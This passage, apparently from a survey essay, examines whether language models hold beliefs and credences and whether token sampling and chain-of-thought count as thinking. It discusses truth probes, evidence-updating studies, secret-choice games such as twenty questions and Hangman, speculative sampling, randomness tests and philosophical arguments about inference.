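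On this account, norms of coherence apply only to models that aim at truth. There is reason for a system that is supposed to describe the world to be consistent, because the world doesn't contradict itself, but there is no such reason for a system whose only task is to model text from the internet, which does. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The argument scores credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0.

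Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. The two add up to more than 1, which breaks the rules of probability. Changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 gives a better score whatever happens:

| Credence in rain / no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, meaning ones that break the rules of probability, there are coherent credences that are more accurate however the world turns out. A system that aims at accuracy therefore ought to have coherent credences, but whether it does is an empirical question. Hofweber and colleagues admit that incoherent answers from a tuned model are hard to interpret, because they could come from a failure of rationality or from faithful learning of incoherent text.

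The calibration results are awkward for Hofweber and colleagues. They define credence using token probabilities, but post-training has distorted those probabilities in the very models they count as believers. Raters also reward helpfulness and tone, and they can only reward what they *think* is true. If raters like agreeable answers, the probability of "Yes" may rise across many questions, and each rise would count as a stronger belief under the definition. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the definition to "revealed" belief, because it wouldn't work for a model that could lie.

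Other philosophers don't accept that a pretrained model must lack beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal, which is much the same point Scott Alexander makes about evolution. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that a state that is true only because truth helps with prediction still isn't a belief. The two sides disagree about whether belief depends on what a state is for or on what it does, and measuring the output distribution won't settle that.

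### Looking for truth inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the network. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate model that receives some of the network's internal numbers but not the sentence itself, and has to tell whether the sentence is true. It is a bit like using a brain scan to find out whether someone believes what she is reading. For an internal representation to count as belief-like, they set four standards, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

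- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, what the probe reads off is mostly true.
- Coherence: the representation is consistent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the network relies on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, to work out what to write.

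Accuracy alone is a poor test of what a probe has found. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could tell true sentences from false ones well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

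Researchers can easily add negations to the data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers have to test probes on well-established facts, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a statement would do well on such a test. It would also pass a test of coherence, since what most people believe is reasonably consistent. The probes that Burns and colleagues trained for coherence instead of accuracy were also fragile.

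The evidence on uniformity was mixed at the time. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities could differ between plain and negated versions. They also ran one of the few tests of whether a model uses such a pattern. They asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the pattern that seemed to mark it as true, and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. If altering the pattern systematically makes a model's answers worse, that's evidence that the network uses it to represent truth. The evidence would be more convincing if changing a belief also changed behaviour that depends on it. For instance, a model that no longer represented umbrellas as keeping people dry might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain.

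Truth probes have shown that networks contain information about whether sentences are true, and that this information sometimes affects the answer. Keeling and Street say the information might belong to an attitude other than belief. They also say that even if it does belong to a belief, a state that marks a sentence as true or false isn't a credence, because credences come in degrees.

### How confidence responds to evidence

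A credence should also change in the right way when evidence comes in. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions together with passages of different kinds. According to the Bayesian standard they used, supporting evidence should raise confidence in a hypothesis, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The questions came from sets of science questions, trivia and arithmetic word problems. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, with the confidence that it stated in words:

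| Passage supplied | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanation plus sentences contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| About half of the correct explanation | 94.8% | 82% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| False explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 86.1% | 70% |

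Supporting evidence raised confidence in every test. Irrelevant passages lowered it, in this case more than false ones did. When the researchers took the irrelevant passages from an unrelated field, confidence moved back towards its original level. False explanations had inconsistent effects. On the arithmetic problems, they raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

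Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow Bayesian principles only in part. A stronger conclusion is difficult because the study measures a model's confidence only in the answer it gives. Suppose a model first answers "mitochondria" with 90% confidence and then, after a false passage, "chloroplasts" with 80%. Measured confidence falls by ten points, but the two figures are for different answers. The model's confidence in "mitochondria" may have fallen much further, as a Bayesian would expect if the model treated the passage as reliable. The models' response to irrelevant passages is a clearer failure, since those passages also made the answers worse.

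The study also compared the three ways of measuring confidence. Stronger evidence, such as a claim from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, generally raised confidence when the researchers asked the models for it or counted repeated answers. It didn't reliably raise token probabilities. If all three methods measured a single credence, their results should have moved together. Both models are now old, and Kim and colleagues say that their results don't settle whether language models have beliefs.

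### One number behind many answers

More recent models give more consistent answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treated a credence as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly, and tested whether one number could explain many different answers. They used three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game where players have secret roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, and for each case a model answered 16 separate prompts at temperature 1. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating or range, and thirteen for a decision.

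The researchers then inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. Their statistical model required a decision to become more likely as the number rose, so that the number had to behave like a degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was much lower for less capable models. Using two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions.

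For the best models, the answer to the one question that asked for a probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. So the randomness of a single report, which worried Keeling and Street, does little harm in practice.

Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one version, the model should act if the probability exceeded one third. In another, missing a real case counted twice as heavily as a false alarm, and in a third, the model could take a bet that won two points or lost one. All three imply the same probability threshold for acting. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers display, stayed close to the instructed threshold in every version.

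These results count against reading credences directly from the output distribution. If a capable model has a credence of 0.6 and its instructions are to act on any credence above one third, it will say "Yes" almost every time, so the probability of "Yes" will be close to 1. Similarly, someone who is 75% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and has to answer "true" or "false" will say "true" every time, even if asked a hundred times.

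When two of the models wrote out reasoning before giving a probability, about half the variation in their answers to the same case came from which reasoning they happened to sample, so the probability isn't a fixed property of the network either.

Whether the hidden number is a belief depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish a conception common in economics, where credences are just numbers that summarise a consistent pattern of choices, from one where a credence is a real inner state that helps to cause the choices. They think most researchers mean the second. The capable models in this experiment come close to having credences in the first sense. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Answering that sceptic would require finding the number inside a network and showing that changing it changes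 the decisions, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use applied to degrees of belief.

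## What the random draw contributes

The program picks a token after the forward pass is over. A number from a pseudo-random number generator determines which candidate it picks. The generator is a short routine that starts from a value called the seed and does arithmetic on it to produce a stream of numbers with no obvious pattern. It has no access to the text, and a computer game could use the same routine to shuffle cards.

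The random draw can seem hard to reconcile with thinking. A person's considered answer isn't supposed to depend on chance, and it is odd to say that a system believes the sky is blue if a higher random number would have made it write "grey".

### Removing the chance

An operator can test the objection by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw. The program then always takes the most probable token (greedy choice), so the same question should get the same answer, though in practice rounding differences on parallel hardware can make two runs diverge. The training, parameters and forward pass stay the same. The two sides can't be disagreeing about chance, because removing it would hardly change the mind of anyone who denied that the chatbot thought, or of anyone who defended the claim. Block's lookup-table machine would likewise be no more intelligent if it typed out the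 first suitable conversation on its list instead of a random one.

Sampling and greedy choice are also more alike than they seem. A random number generator restarted from the same seed produces the same numbers, so sampled text can be as repeatable as greedy text. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, treat greedy choice as a special case of sampling in which the program sets every probability except the largest to zero and rescales before drawing. When the program takes the top token, it only applies a fixed rule to the network's scores. This doesn't add an inner act of choice either, as Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*.

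Chance affects how much a single answer shows about the model. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, factual records such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked questions such as whether the log recorded more than five. Sampling sometimes produced a false answer even when the network gave the true one a higher probability. The sampling settings usually ruled out the false answer, but where it remained possible, about one sampled answer in five was false. Reading such an answer as what the model preferred to say would be a mistake, and calling it a lie would be a bigger one.

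### Choosing a method to suit the goal

Whether a program should pick tokens at random depends on what the text is for. In *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, Trauger and Tewari (2025) assume a network that has learned the true probabilities perfectly and work out which ways of picking tokens achieve which goals.

Suppose the network writes two-word weather summaries. The first word is "heavy" with probability 0.6 and "light" with probability 0.4. After "heavy", the next word is "rain" with probability 0.55 and "snow" with probability 0.45. After "light", it is "snow" with probability 0.9 and "rain" with probability 0.1. The four phrases then have these probabilities: heavy rain 0.33, heavy snow 0.27, light rain 0.04 and light snow 0.36. The table compares four ways of producing a summary, assuming the correct summary follows the same probabilities. The last column measures how well each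 method imitates those probabilities, using the log loss of the distribution of phrases it produces.

| Method | Output | Chance the whole phrase is right | Average words right | Log loss as an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | heavy rain | 0.33 | 0.97 | infinite |
| Likeliest phrase | light snow | 0.36 | 1.03 | infinite |
| Likeliest word in each position | heavy snow | 0.27 | 1.23 | infinite |
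| Sampling at temperature 1 | any of the four | 0.31 | 1.05 | 1.75 bits |

"Light snow" is the most likely phrase, but "heavy snow" has the most correct words on average, because "snow" has an overall probability of 0.63 in the second position. Greedy choice produces "heavy rain", which is not the best by either standard.

Trauger and Tewari cover both standards, and others between them, with a loss that counts how many stretches of *N* consecutive tokens differ from the correct text. With *N* = 1, the loss is the number of wrong tokens, and with *N* equal to the length of the text, it depends only on whether the whole text is right. They prove that a random method is not optimal under this loss if it has any chance of producing a text that isn't among the best, so ordinary sampling is almost never optimal. Greedy choice and similar methods that look a few tokens ahead aren't guaranteed to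 be optimal either. Even in simulations with short texts and very uneven probabilities, these methods failed to minimise the number of wrong tokens about 10% of the time. No method whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the text finds the best output for every distribution.

Random sampling is better than a deterministic method when the goal is to imitate text. A method that always gives the same output assigns zero probability to other phrases that really occur, so its log loss is infinite. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the learned distribution exactly, while any other temperature distorts it unless all the possible texts are equally probable or only one is possible.

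A user may instead want the best answer, which isn't always the most likely one. The base model that gave "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3 as the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" every time under greedy choice. With sampling, it answers correctly 30% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten draws is right is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. If another program can recognise a right answer, as it often can with computer code or a formal proof, sampling ten times and checking is far better than taking the most likely answer. The random draw then supplies variety, rather like trial and error in human problem-solving, but it doesn't identify which attempt succeeded.

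### Two routes to the same probabilities

You can't tell from the output distribution whether a program drew the token directly from it. Large networks generate text slowly because each token normally requires its own forward pass. Speculative sampling, a method from Leviathan and colleagues, speeds this up by having a small, fast model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks together.

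Let the large model's probability for a token be *p* and the small model's be *q*. The program draws a token from the small model's distribution and accepts it with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p-q)$, the amounts by which the small model underrated each token. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, with *p* = (0.6, 0.4) and *q* = (0.8, 0.2):

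| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model proposes the token | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Program accepts it if proposed | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 1 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drawn after a rejection | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The small model proposes A too often, so the program rejects a quarter of those proposals. This happens 20% of the time overall, and the program always replaces A with B, because B is the only token to which the small model gave too low a probability. The resulting probabilities exactly match the large model's.

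The same thing happens with any number of tokens, as the proof in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) shows. The chance that the small model proposes a token and the program accepts it is $q \cdot \min(1, p/q)$, which equals $\min(p, q)$. The chance of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these amounts, which equals the sum of $\max(0, p-q)$ over all tokens. That sum is also what the replacement probabilities have to be divided by to add up to 1, so it cancels, and replacements add $\max(0, p-q)$ to each token. Together the two parts give

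$$\min(p,q) + \max(0,\,p-q) = p$$

Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster this way. In one example with smaller models, a 38-token sentence needed only nine runs of the larger model. The guarantee holds however bad the small model is, because a worse one only has more of its proposals rejected. The small model can be a table of which word tends to follow which, or even a program that proposes tokens at random.

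In the example with A and B, the program keeps the small model's proposal 80% of the time. No amount of the resulting text would show whether the program had drawn each token directly from the large model's distribution or had filtered the small model's proposals. Block made a similar point about whole conversations, which don't reveal the process that produced them. But the large model still has to calculate its own probabilities to check the proposals, so speculative sampling doesn't show that a simpler computation could replace the large model's. It does make it harder to defend the view that the large model picked each token.

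### Whether the chatbot had an object in mind

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider what happens when a user tells a chatbot to think of the object. When the user gives up and asks what it was, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this couldn't happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start. Instead, it makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, and every answer narrows the range of objects it might name.

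Shkolnikov's experiments count against the idea that the chatbot did settle on an object and the random draw garbled its report. He showed the two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A network's state depends only on the tokens it has processed, so each model's state after that reply was the same in every run, and it couldn't have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Yet when he asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. In another version, the conversation stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So when there is a choice to report, the random draw rarely changes the answer.

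Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model commit to a hidden choice either. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, asked models to secretly select one of ten numbers, or one of ten entities such as animals, and then answer another model's questions. After each turn they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which option the model had selected. At temperature 0, GPT-4o changed the option it named on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the entity game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed it on every turn with numbers but only 12% of turns with entities. Both models changed it at least once in every game.

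Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question adds tokens to the conversation, so the reply shows which option the model favours after reading the question, and that if the model never made a choice, there was nothing to drift. He found similar changes when the conversation contained no choice and almost none when it did. His explanation fits both results, but he is the sole author of the preprint and tested only two models. Another network might still settle on an option internally before anyone asks.

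Suppose a chatbot is hosting a game of Hangman. The visible letters are "_a_e", the secret word could be "cake" or "game", and the player guesses "k". The right response is yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chatbot with access only to the visible conversation can't give the right response in both cases, because the conversation is the same in both and so are its output probabilities. Randomness doesn't help, since a chatbot that says yes half the time would be wrong half the time for either word.

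The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A program that used "cake" in every game could answer consistently from the visible conversation alone. To have a different secret in each game, a chatbot needs both a source of variation and somewhere to keep the result. The random draw supplies the variation, but in the basic loop the only record of a draw is the text. When Shkolnikov let sampling pick one of the ten options and left the result in the conversation, the models' later answers followed it about 99% of the time. A draw can therefore create a commitment that didn't exist before, if the program records the result.

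Developers can give the chatbot a hidden place to record the object, such as the private monologue that Shanahan and colleagues suggest. Models that write out reasoning before they answer can record it there, but Baldelli and colleagues describe standard chat interfaces that discard the reasoning after each turn. They report the failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. Models became consistent again when they had a private memory that carried over to the next turn. Without one, a medical student may practise diagnosis on a chatbot that plays a patient but has no particular disease.

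*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) uses the same kind of case to reach a stronger conclusion, that ordinary language models have no thoughts. It defines a "thought" as hidden information that influences the output and isn't a deterministic function of the visible input. In its example, a chatbot says that it has picked rock, paper or scissors but hasn't revealed which. The paper argues that if the chatbot really has picked, its probabilities should already strongly favour one option.

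The definition is too narrow. Someone who hears "What is 17 plus 25?" and silently works out 42 has presumably had a thought, even though the question determines the answer. Making a secret choice requires information beyond the question, but most reasoning doesn't.

People can also play twenty questions without choosing an object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game with a language model and compares it to a "surprise version" told by the physicist John Wheeler. Wheeler's friends secretly agreed not to choose a word. Each could answer his questions however they liked, as long as they had some word in mind that fitted all the answers so far. The players had to think harder than usual, because they needed a new word whenever someone else's answer ruled out the old one. The regenerated answer is good evidence that a chatbot committed to nothing at the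 start, but it doesn't rule out that thinking went into its answers.

### Sampling in human judgement

According to one theory in psychology, chance is part of how people think. People often can't calculate the probabilities of everything that might be true, so they think of a few possibilities, with more probable ones more likely to come to mind, and base their judgments on those.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested a consequence of this idea in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the improvement was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. A second guess shouldn't have helped if the first had used everything the person knew, but it could help if each guess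 reflects only a few samples, because two guesses would then contain more information than one.

Vul and colleagues argue in *One and Done?* (2014) that relying on so few samples can be sensible. Suppose that, given what a person knows, one of two options has a 0.7 probability of being right. Always choosing that option would be right 70% of the time. Someone who draws one sample and follows it is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time, and someone who follows the majority of three samples is right about 61% of the time. Suppose also that a right answer wins a point, a wrong one loses a point, and acting takes as long as drawing a sample. Deciding from one sample then earns an average of 0.08 points per unit of time, while deciding from three earns about 0.06, because the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the extra time.

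Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016), use sampling to explain why people can deal well with uncertainty yet make elementary mistakes about probability. A mind that only draws samples never needs to represent a probability as a number. But a small set of samples can be unrepresentative, and the wording of a question can affect which possibilities come to mind first. This would help explain why people sometimes judge a detailed description to be more probable than a general one that includes it.

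If something like this theory is right, a process can include a random step and still count as thought. The evidence is indirect, though, since it comes mostly from patterns in people's answers, and noisy or fading memory could produce some of the same patterns. The comparison with language models is also loose.

In these theories, people sample possible states of the world, such as a number of airports, whereas the program samples tokens. A draw between "Yes" and "Sure" doesn't choose between different claims about the world. The draw resembles sampling a hypothesis only when the tokens lead to different claims.

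A person can keep a sample without saying it aloud, as when someone playing twenty questions thinks of a penguin and answers with it in mind. A language model's random draw affects later forward passes only through the token it adds to the text. The brain also presumably generates its own variability, whereas the network relies on separate code for it. This raises the question of whether a model can produce randomness when a task calls for it.

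### Asking a model to be random

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to draw a number from a stated distribution, such as a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. They used 1,024 separate calls for each test so that no call could depend on an earlier one, and compared the answers with the target. The models favoured certain numbers, such as 7 and 42. For all four models whose test results the paper sets out, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, the p-values were below $10^{-40}$. (A p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the model really were sampling from the target distribution.)

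Uneven choices can matter in practice. In one test, a model had to choose which of four servers to inspect and was instructed to pick each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. An attacker who learns the model's habits will attack the server it inspects least often, and so succeeds with probability $1 - \min_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the chance that the model inspects server *i*. With equal probabilities, the attacker's chance of success is 75%. Against three Gemini models, it was between 96.6% and 99.9%, even though strong models could say that picking uniformly was the best strategy.

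The sampling program supplies randomness, so a lack of it doesn't cause the failure. If a model answers directly with one digit, it only has to give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and the program then draws one at random. The base version of the open model OLMo 3 comes fairly close, with probabilities between 5.7% and 13.6%, but the version trained further for reasoning gives the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Gu and colleagues suggest that post-training may make the problem much worse, which would fit the loss of variety that reinforcement learning can cause.

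Raising the temperature made the results more even, but they still failed the tests, and at extreme settings the models often didn't produce a properly formatted number.

The models did much better when the prompt supplied a random number. In one example, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied the number by seven to get about 4.5, rounded down to 4, and picked the colour at that position, counting from zero, which was purple. With supplied numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for ten equally likely digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the bell-shaped normal distribution. Given the code of a pseudo-random number generator and a seed, Qwen3-8B worked through the steps in text and got the right digit 97.5% of the time. When the models had to choose the seed themselves, the bias returned. They can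 evidently convert one random number into another, but they don't reliably produce the first one.

People aren't good at choosing at random either. Many favour 7 when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, and people tend to avoid repeats when making up a random sequence. When the prompt listed all its earlier digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro also avoided digits it had just used, although the overall frequencies were reasonably even. A person who needs a random choice can toss a coin, and a model can run a random number generator as a tool. Gu and colleagues found, however, that the model sometimes had to be told to set a new seed each time.

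## Whether a run of sampled tokens amounts to thinking

Someone multiplying 4,738 by 6,291 will probably write down partial results and use them in later steps. A language model can do something similar by writing a chain of thought before it answers, because each sampled token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length. So even if a single forward pass is too short to count as thinking, a long run of them might not be too short.

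### What the loop adds

A network has a fixed number of layers. In a forward pass, each layer works on what the layer below has computed for the current token and the earlier ones. Results only move upwards, so one that first appears in the top layer at one token can't reach the bottom layer at the next unless the program samples a token that carries it and feeds that token back in. A longer text therefore lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but hardly any more in sequence.

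Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They count the longest chain of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out without producing readable text on the way. Adding up eight numbers counts as three operations, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, the chain has at most

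$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

operations, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, the chain can run through all 1,000 forward passes, and the limit rises to nearly 12 million. These are upper limits. A much shorter chain might compute the same thing, and finding the shortest is probably infeasible.

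Some problems seem to need the longer chain, such as tracking five cups in a row through a long list of shuffles. Where each cup ends up depends on the order of the shuffles. By contrast, a machine can check whether a list contains an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once, since their order doesn't matter.

Earlier research had shown that a standard transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. Computer scientists widely believe that the cup problem isn't one of them, though nobody has proved it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that writing intermediate tokens before answering removes this limit. A transformer of fixed depth that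 writes a given number of intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with the same number of gates can solve.

The proof relies on the model writing down the output of one gate at a time. Take the formula "(a and b) or (not c)", where a is true and b and c are false. The model writes "false" for "a and b", then "true" for "not c", and finally "true" for the whole formula. Each forward pass only has to look up one or two earlier values and apply a single operation, which even a shallow network can do. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem and two others that seem to need serial computation. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out the steps, but without them the networks either needed many layers or failed.

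How much the model writes also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer gains from writing different amounts. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the results, including the case where the model can write without limit. The second column of this table is for an input of 1,000 tokens.

| Growth of the chain of thought | Example | What it allows |
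|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of the input length | about 10 tokens | Very little; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| In proportion to the input length | 1,000 tokens | Following any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| With a power of the input length | 1,000,000 tokens (the square) | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
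| Without limit | any number | Anything a computer program can compute |

The proofs apply to somewhat idealised transformers. They show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. They also treat the next token as a fixed function of the text, so the extra power does not come from the random draw.

Some answers depend on results that the model has to write down first, so the sampling loop does more than put a finished answer into words. That doesn't make the process thinking, since a program that sorts a mailing list also carries out a long serial computation.

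### Movement between thoughts

Gottlieb and colleagues describe thinking as movement between thoughts, which include momentary judgements as well as standing beliefs and desires. They allow that all of this could happen unconsciously. Someone who goes from the belief that it rained last night to the belief that the ground is wet has done some thinking. On this definition, a run of tokens involves thinking only if the system has thoughts along the way and moves from one to the next in the right way. A program that prints "It rained last night" followed by "The ground is wet" may or may not meet that condition.

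Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT doesn't meet it:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT doesn't think.

Both premises can be true, even though they seem to contradict each other, as long as ChatGPT doesn't think. If it did, it would have to be both rational and not rational.

Stoljar and Zhang define a rational thinker as one whose inferences are mostly correct, so that its starting beliefs entail or support its conclusions. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that a language model's evidence concerns patterns of words. For example, a model might start from the fact that "Canberra" often follows "The capital of Australia is" and conclude that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Moving from a fact about a word to a conclusion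 about a city is the same kind of mistake as concluding that a city has eight letters because its name does. Stoljar and Zhang accept that the model's conclusions might be about words too. In that case its inferences could be correct, but it would only be thinking about words.

This premise is less secure than it looks, because people also learn a lot of geography from words. Someone who has never been to Australia believes that Canberra is the capital because she learned it from books and teachers, and reliable books are good evidence about cities. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that she understands the words and has reason to trust the books. But then their argument depends on showing that a model lacks that understanding, which is part of the dispute.

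Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. Stoljar and Zhang intend it as a generalisation that allows for ordinary human errors and biases. They defend it by imagining an individual whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than to call it an extremely irrational thinker.

The reply is that a bad inference is still an inference. A pupil who draws the wrong conclusion in a maths assignment has still drawn a conclusion. Since making inferences is a way of thinking, a system that makes only bad ones is still thinking, though badly. Gottlieb and colleagues check this against three theories of inference.

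- Boghossian requires a person to take her premises to support her conclusion, and she can do so when they don't.
- Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that a mind infers when it follows a built-in rule that depends on the form of its thoughts and not on their subject. The rule could be a bad one, such as going from "If it rained, the ground is wet" and "The ground is wet" to "It rained".
- Cameron Buckner counts some judgements of similarity as inferences. He describes lions that learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. Gottlieb and colleagues add a lioness that misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked in the head. She made an inference, and it was wrong.

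This shows that *irrational* systems think. But a system can also fail to be rational because it makes no inferences, as a rock does. Stoljar and Zhang could say that a system whose states never support one another is better described this way, since we recognise the pupil's mistake as a wrong inference partly because the pupil gets other problems right. The reply refutes the general claim that thinkers have to be rational, but it doesn't show that a language model's transitions are inferences, and Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that they are.

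### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues think there is a third possibility between reasoning and not thinking. Someone who hears the word "unscrupulous" might think of lawyers without concluding anything about them. This is thinking, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was correct. They claim that language models, if they think at all, probably think only in this way.

One way to tell association from inference is to ask what can change a transition. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and gets sick, and afterwards the smell makes her nauseous. If she learns that somebody had poisoned that particular plate, she has an excellent reason to stop blaming lutefisk, but the smell will probably still make her feel sick. Extinction, in which she meets the smell many times without getting ill, can weaken the link, and so can counterconditioning, in which the smell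 comes with something pleasant. According to this test, a transition is associative if extinction and counterconditioning can change it directly but reasons can't.

They apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does.

| Intervention | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" reads all of Wikipedia and stops continuing "sleep" with "furiously" | Extinction |
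| Training on human ratings | Raters mark down "that's a stupid question" until the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Changing settings such as temperature | A higher temperature makes answers more varied | Not a direct change to any transition, rather like putting an electrode in a brain |
| Talking to the model | The user gives it a reason to change its answer | Not a rational change either |

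The answer depends almost entirely on the last row. Teachers also use marks and repetition, but we don't conclude that their pupils only form associations, because pupils can also respond to arguments.

Suppose a model names Baltimore as the capital of Texas, the user objects, "Baltimore is not in Texas", and the model corrects itself to Austin. The model seems to be responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the user's message is a good reason to drop the answer, but they deny that it can be the model's own reason. They argue that a subject has to believe a reason to act for it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its parameters, which a conversation doesn't change.

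They give the same answer to a case that they admit doesn't look much like association. If a prompt shows that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. They also consider whether the message might work by rationally redirecting the model's attention. But on the theory they use, attention is rational only when an inference controls it, so we would already need to know whether the model makes inferences.

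The assumption that beliefs have to be in the parameters is doubtful. Some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories but can follow a short argument and change their minds because of it. If acting for a reason required a permanent change, the argument couldn't give them a reason to act, which would be an odd conclusion. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, and the numbers a network computes while it processes a conversation might encode one.

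Their assumption would also rule out reasoning in any chain of thought, which is a lot to conclude from where a system stores its information. The steps a model writes leave its parameters unchanged too. Under this assumption, a model could derive a long proof line by line, using each result in the next, and none of those results could be its reason for anything.

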